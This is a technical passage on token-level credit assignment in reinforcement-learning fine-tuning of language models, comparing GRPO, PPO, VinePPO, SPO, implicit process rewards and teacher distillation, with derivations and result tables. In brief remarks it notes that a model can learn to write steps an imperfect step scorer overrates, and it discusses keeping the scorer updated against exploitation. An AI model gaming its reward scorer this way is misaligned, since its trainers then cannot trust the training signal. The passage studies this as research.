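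In Intervention Training, the gain before fine-tuning came almost entirely from the corrected text, since restarting before the error hardly helped on its own. The correction's location may still affect how well the model learns from it. Models fine-tuned on complete reference solutions, or on complete solutions the model had rewritten using the reference, solved fewer problems than those fine-tuned on single corrected steps, although the information came from the same source. Yang, Bai and colleagues point out that a single corrected step leaves most of the text as the model wrote it, which makes it easier to learn without disturbing other predictions.

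Cliff-DPO both trains at selected positions and supplies preferred tokens that have passed a test of 64 rollouts. Ko and colleagues didn't separate these effects with a control that used pairs from random positions. Such a control would apply the same rollouts to the ten most likely tokens at each random position and prefer the one with the highest success rate. If those pairs worked nearly as well, the compute-intensive search for cliffs would add little.

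## What is a separate score for every token worth?

Cliff-DPO and pivotal token search use many rollouts to train on a few tokens. Training can also use every token and give each its own score. How to assign credit and how much weight to give each token in the loss are separate choices. Ordinary GRPO gives all tokens in a response the same credit and the same weight. Wang and colleagues kept the shared credit but masked most of the tokens. PPO assigns credit to each token separately but weights all tokens equally.

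### Dividing one result among the tokens

Suppose a token's score is the change it makes in the success probability. Added over a whole response, these scores give

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(V_t-V_{t-1}) = V_T-V_0 = R-V_0$$

because every value between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. In the coat trace that ends at 75, the tokens share a total of −0.60, whereas GRPO, before normalisation, would give every one of them the full −0.60.

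Token scores of this kind therefore only divide the response's result among its tokens, and add no information about how good the response was. This also means that a model can't gain extra credit by writing more steps, because splitting a step in two divides its credit between the parts.

Other scores lack this protection. *DeepSeekMath* describes a version of GRPO in which a reward model scores each step, and each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onward. If every step scores +0.5, the first token of a ten-step solution gets an advantage of 5, while the first token of the same solution written in five steps gets 2.5. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, notes that summing imperfect step scores also sums their errors, and that the model can learn to write steps the scorer overrates.

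### The price of a label

When the success probability is near 0.5, the difference between two estimates from $N$ rollouts each has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.5/N}$. For a true change of $d$ to equal 1.96 standard errors, the usual mark for significance at the 5 percent level, we need

$$N = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.5}{d^2} \approx \frac{1.92}{d^2}$$

| Change in success probability | Rollouts needed from each prefix |
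|---|---|
| 0.2 | 48 |
| 0.1 | 192 |
| 0.05 | 768 |
| 0.01 | 19,200 |

Even with this many rollouts, the estimated change would pass the mark only about half the time.

Most tokens belong near the bottom of the table, because large jumps in success probability have to be rare. In a 1,000-token trace, the average squared change is at most 0.00025. Near a success probability of 0.5, the noise from 64 rollouts per prefix adds a variance 31 times that limit, so about 97 percent of the variation in the labels would be noise. A few tokens with large effects would still stand out, but each of the other labels would be almost worthless on its own.

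An error in one estimate also makes the scores of two adjacent tokens wrong. If the success probability stays at 0.50 but the three estimates are 0.50, 0.40 and 0.50, one token scores −0.10 and the next +0.10, when both should score 0. The two errors cancel, so the total is still correct.

*From Reasoning to Agentic* adds that feeding a text back to the model may not exactly restore the state in which the model wrote it. It recommends measuring the same prefix repeatedly and reporting how much the results differ.

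### What accurate scores would correct

The strongest reason to score each token separately is that a reliable score of zero removes false credit. Yu and colleagues estimated the amount of false credit on 500 MATH problems. An outside language model divided each response into small steps and judged every step without knowing whether the final answer was right. In wrong responses, 51.5 percent of the steps were correct but GRPO penalised them, and in right responses, 6.6 percent were wrong but GRPO rewarded them.

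The damage to training is smaller than these percentages suggest, because false credit for harmless steps averages out over many responses, though this takes longer when solutions are long. Yang, Bai and colleagues found that on harder problems, more than 60 percent of first errors came after the 50th step, so shared credit would penalise at least 50 sound steps in most of these failures.

Separate scores can also provide a training signal when every response in a group has the same result. In a GRPO run by Yu and colleagues with eight responses per question, 58.77 percent of training steps produced such a group, for which the outcome gave no signal. If a question has a success probability of 0.1, all eight responses fail 43 percent of the time, although some may have come much closer than others. Rollouts from their prefixes could detect this, but they wouldn't help if the model never succeeds,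 because every prefix then has a success probability of zero.

Exact scores would leave little need to mask neutral tokens, since a token with a score of zero contributes nothing to the update. When the scores are noisy, weighting all tokens equally does harm, because the errors in the scores of hundreds of neutral tokens affect the update.

### Learning the scores from final answers

A learned scorer can reduce the noise by pooling evidence across traces. If thousands of responses to discount problems go wrong after adding the percentage back, the scorer can learn to give "add" a lower score in a new problem without any rollouts. PPO's value network is meant to do this, but Kazemnejad and colleagues found that it performs poorly. *Segment Policy Optimization* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) suggests that each question is almost a separate environment, and that a handful of responses per question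 is too few to learn from.

Unlike the token-level reward model by Chen, Yang and colleagues, which learns from pairs of answers, the one in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) needs only a label for each complete response. It trains a language model $\pi_\phi$ and scores each token by comparing its probability with that from a frozen reference model:

$$r_t = \beta \log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid \text{question}, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid \text{question}, y_{<t})}$$

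Training raises the sum of these scores for right responses and lowers it for wrong ones. Suppose the reference model gives "add" a probability of 0.41 and "divide" 0.59, and training changes these to 0.20 and 0.80. With $\beta = 1$, "add" scores −0.72 and "divide" scores +0.30. These scores are called implicit rewards because the scorer has no separate output for them.

The running total at any token is a kind of average of the final totals that could follow, so each score is again a difference between successive expectations. But these expectations are of the scorer's final total, taken over continuations by the reference model. The scores add up to that final total, which can differ from $R - V_0$.

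Outcome labels also constrain only the sum of the token scores. A scorer could fit the coat responses by penalising "75" at the end and ignoring "add". *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) describes this as a mismatch between training, which fits a label for the whole sequence, and later use, which scores its prefixes. It proposes learning the values of prefixes instead. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) likewise reports that implicit token rewards can fit the training data but often generalise poorly, and it scores whole turns of a conversation.

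*Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (2025) introduced PRIME, which keeps updating the scorer during reinforcement learning. In each round, the model writes new responses, the scorer rates their tokens, and the final answers supply labels for updating the scorer. This makes it harder for the model to exploit an outdated scorer. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Base, PRIME was 2.5 times as sample-efficient as training on outcomes alone and improved results on hard mathematics problems by 6.9 percent. Imperfect token scores can therefore be useful, but the gain doesn't show that the highest and lowest scores fall on the tokens that rollouts would select.

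*Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) tried rewards based on a language-model judge, on matching intermediate values and on entropy, with several ways of dividing the text into steps. None gave a useful learning signal on either of two datasets at any of three model sizes. Any plausible reward suited one kind of task, such as linear algebra, but not another.

### One score for each segment

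The changes in success probability add up, so the score of a whole segment is the success probability at its end minus the probability at its start. The tokens in between need no rollouts. VinePPO, by Kazemnejad and colleagues, scores reasoning steps this way and consistently outperformed PPO and methods with shared credit on several mathematics tasks.

The number of rollouts can be small. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) ran VinePPO with three per prefix, and Guo and colleagues found four or nine sufficient for their method. With nine, a segment score near 0.5 has a standard error of 0.24, which is too noisy to diagnose a single trace. But training averages over many traces, and shared credit is even noisier. If a model succeeds half the time, shared credit has a variance of 0.25, compared with 0.056 for a segment score from nine rollouts.

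It isn't clear that this reduction justifies the extra computation. Nine rollouts from each of ten evenly spaced prefixes generate about as much text as 50 complete responses. Averaging over 50 ordinary responses would reduce the noise fifty-fold if their training signals fully combined, while the segment scores reduce it four- or fivefold. But responses to the same question diverge, so their training signals combine only in part, and training on 50 responses takes more computation than using rollouts just to estimate values.

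In the experiments by Guo and colleagues, segment scores did win over GRPO in the same running time. They trained RhoMath, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, on GSM8K. Their method, SPO, first marks every token that had a probability below a threshold, then divides the response so that each segment contains five marked tokens. This avoids spending rollouts on passages where the success probability can hardly change. A further option applies the segment's score only to the marked tokens. The accuracies show the effect of each choice:

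| Credit | All tokens in the loss | Only low-probability tokens in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| One score per response (GRPO) | 45.7% | 53.6% |
| One score per segment (SPO) | 55.0% | 56.7% |

Segment scores added 9.3 points without the mask but only 3.1 with it. The mask alone therefore gave most of the improvement over ordinary GRPO, with no extra rollouts. Guo and colleagues suggest that the mask reduces overfitting, which was severe here. Under GRPO, training accuracy kept rising while validation accuracy stalled. A similar mask made GRPO worse on Yang, Luo and colleagues' logic puzzles, so the benefit doesn't carry over to every task.

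Using segments with two marked tokens instead of five improved results only slightly, while segments with 100 did much worse. GSM8K answers are short, so a segment with 100 marked tokens probably covers the entire response.

For longer reasoning, SPO arranges its samples as a tree. The model writes six openings, continues each in six ways, and completes each of those in six ways, which gives 216 finished responses. The value of a branch is the average result of the responses that grow from it, and its advantage is its value relative to the values of its siblings. SPO uses all the branches for training as well as for estimating these values.

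With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, segment credit raised accuracy on MATH500 from 62.0 percent under GRPO to 73.6 percent when responses were limited to about 2,000 tokens. At 4,000 tokens, accuracy rose from 75.2 to 82.8 percent. At 32,000 tokens, it rose only from 84.0 to 84.8 percent, and both methods scored 33.3 percent on AIME 2024. Segment credit seems mainly to have taught the model to reach its answers sooner.

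### How much do 32 tokens hide?

Longer segments are cheaper and less noisy, but they blur the location of a change. The noise in a segment's score still comes from only two estimates, while the average squared change grows in proportion to the segment's length. The table sets this calculation, for a 1,000-token trace near 0.5 and 64 rollouts per prefix, beside the chunk-size test in which Ko and colleagues looked for their 709 cliffs at wider spacings:

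| Tokens scored together | Prefixes to measure | True variation relative to noise, at most | Cliffs recovered | Flagged chunks that contain a cliff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.03 | 100% (by definition) | 100% (by definition) |
| 4 | 250 | 0.13 | 40.7% | 60.2% |
| 8 | 125 | 0.26 | 37.9% | 60.8% |
| 16 | 63 | 0.51 | 35.9% | 62.1% |
| 32 | 32 | 1.02 | 34.5% | 62.3% |

Almost all of the loss occurs between one token and four. Going from four tokens to 32 cuts the number of rollouts by seven eighths and loses only another 6.2 percentage points.

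Sampling noise could explain much of this. The deterministic cliffs suggest that about 290 of the 709 cliffs are false alarms. If that is right, and new estimates confirm a moderate real fall a little more than half the time, chunks would recover only about a third of the list even if grouping hid nothing. So we can't tell from this test how many real cliffs disappear inside a chunk, but we could find out by running new rollouts at the missed positions.

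Some of the apparent errors don't matter for training. When several small falls add up to a large one, the chunk's low score is correct even though no single token causes a large fall. When a fall and a recovery cancel, the chunk's score of zero is also correct, but the model gets no signal to avoid the fall or repeat the recovery.

The remaining problem is false credit within the chunk. If one token out of 32 causes a fall of 0.4, the other 31 are penalized for it too, compared with 999 under GRPO. Applying the score only to uncertain tokens would reduce the 31 to about six.

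### Feedback from a teacher on every token

A stronger model can score all the tokens without rollouts. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes a response and a teacher model computes its own next-token probabilities at every position of that response. Xu, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *TIP*, use the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{w} P_S(w)\log\frac{P_S(w)}{P_T(w)}$$

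where $P_S$ and $P_T$ are the probabilities from the student and the teacher at position $t$. The inner sum is a KL divergence. It has no sampling noise from rollouts, but it measures disagreement with the teacher, and a disagreement may have no effect on the answer.

Xu and colleagues sort positions by the student's entropy and by the divergence between student and teacher. The student is uncertain at 40 to 52 percent of positions. It is confident and the teacher agrees at another 40 to 47 percent, so there is little to learn there. It is confident but the teacher disagrees at the remaining 3 to 15 percent. An entropy mask can't distinguish the last two groups because the student's entropy is low in both.

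They trained three students on questions from the DAPO set, using selections of different sizes. For the entropy selections, they drew tokens at random with probabilities proportional to entropy. To find confident disagreements, they multiplied the divergence, computed in the opposite direction, by one minus the rescaled entropy. They also tried a combined score, $1-(1-h)(1-d)$, where $h$ is entropy and $d$ divergence, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A confident disagreement with $h = 0.05$ and $d = 0.8$ scores 0.81, while a confident agreement with $h = 0.05$ and $d = 0.02$ scores 0.07. Each cell gives the accuracy in percent on MATH-500, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025:

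| Tokens in the loss | Qwen3, 8B → 4B | Llama, 70B → 8B | Qwen2.5, 14B → 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 76.7 / 21.9 / 19.4 | 71.0 / 21.5 / 4.9 | 55.1 / 2.4 / 2.1 |
| 50%, by entropy | 78.6 / 23.8 / 20.7 | 74.0 / 25.3 / 7.5 | 54.9 / 3.3 / 1.0 |
| 20%, by entropy | 74.1 / 22.5 / 21.5 | 73.6 / 18.8 / 10.0 | 54.0 / 4.6 / 1.0 |
| 10%, by entropy | 70.8 / 21.1 / 19.2 | 72.5 / 20.6 / 9.3 | 55.1 / 2.7 / 1.3 |
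| 20%, confident disagreements | 75.7 / 20.2 / 19.2 | 71.8 / 20.2 / 4.5 | 54.6 / 2.5 / 3.3 |
| 10%, confident disagreements | 76.1 / 21.5 / 17.1 | 70.4 / 20.8 / 4.1 | 54.1 / 3.3 / 0.8 |
| 50%, combined score | 79.1 / 25.7 / 21.9 | 74.7 / 26.0 / 11.5 | 56.2 / 3.8 / 1.5 |
| 20%, combined score | 77.6 / 24.5 / 23.2 | 74.2 / 21.0 / 10.9 | 55.8 / 5.0 / 1.8 |
| 50%, lowest combined scores | 72.3 / 15.5 / 12.8 | 67.4 / 17.2 / 2.9 | 50.3 / 1.5 / 0.8 |

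Training on half the tokens, chosen by entropy, beat training on all of them in seven of nine comparisons. The gains on MATH-500 for the Qwen3 and Llama students are the most reliable, because repeated sampling would change a difference there by at most about 0.8 points. Many of the AIME differences could be due to chance. Xu and colleagues don't report a run trained on a random half of the tokens, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain depends on entropy.

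Removing more tokens gave mixed results. With a tenth of the tokens, the Qwen3 student fell 5.9 points below full training on MATH-500, while the Llama student stayed 1.5 points above it. The Qwen3 student reached 76.1 percent, close to full training, when trained on a tenth of the tokens chosen for confident disagreement. These tokens contain useful information that an entropy mask discards.

The combined score beat entropy alone in all 18 comparisons, by an average of 1.4 points. But the combined-score runs kept the highest-scoring tokens, while the entropy runs drew theirs at random, so part of the advantage may come from the selection method. The test of whether confidence matters has a similar problem. When a tenth of the tokens were kept, selecting confident disagreements beat selecting the largest disagreements of any kind by about 2 points, but the two rankings used opposite directions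 of the KL divergence.

The paper's theory also doesn't fully match the training loss, because it analyses the divergence in the opposite direction from the one the student trains on. In the coat problem, the student gives "add" 99 percent. If the teacher gives "divide" 95 percent, the divergence in the theory produces a gradient of size 0.94 on each output score. The training divergence produces only 0.075, about a tenth of what it produces when the student is evenly split, so confident errors get a large loss but a weak correction. Still, the teacher's scores can push the student toward "divide" even if the student never samples it, which rollouts from the student can't do.

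A teacher's disagreement can also mark the wrong token. In one of the paper's examples, the student adds 16, 72, 72, 36 and 4 and writes 190 instead of 200. The error is in the first digit, but the highlighted token is the final 0, where the teacher gives a higher probability to 6. That would make the answer 196, which is also wrong. In another example, the student writes the cotangent of B as a fraction that starts with a sine instead of a cosine, but the highlighted token is the B that follows.

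Xu and colleagues also trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student to plan trips. With a 14B teacher, the student scored 11.7 percent when it learned from all tokens, 12.1 percent from half of them, chosen by entropy, and 12.6 percent from the 20 percent where it most confidently disagreed with the teacher. With a 32B teacher, the scores were 12.8, 13.1 and 13.6 percent. They suggest that one confident mistake, such as booking a closed venue, can spoil a whole plan. On this task, the combined score did no better than entropy overall.

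Selecting half the tokens reduced peak memory by 23 to 47 percent, but it didn't reduce the amount of supervision, because the teacher still had to process each response in full.

### Where to spend a limited budget

Suppose we can afford 6,400 rollouts for a 1,000-token trace with a success probability near 0.5:

| What we score | Rollouts per prefix | Standard error of each score |
|---|---|---|
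| Every token | 6.4 | 0.28 |
| Every 32-token segment | 200 | 0.05 |
| One suspected token | 3,200 | 0.0125 |

Scoring every token is the worst use of these rollouts. Reinforcement learning needs a signal from the whole response, so segment scores suit it better, and the segments should end near uncertain tokens, where the success probability can change. For preference pairs or for diagnosing a failure, it makes sense to first find a segment where the success probability falls a lot, then use the remaining rollouts inside it, as pivotal token search does.

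Scoring every token is worthwhile when one pass through a teacher or a trained scorer produces all the scores. Even then, it helps to drop the tokens on which a confident student and its teacher agree. Without a good scorer or many rollouts, shared credit with a mask is a sensible starting point, since it achieved 7.9 of the 11 points that SPO gained over GRPO in the GSM8K experiment.
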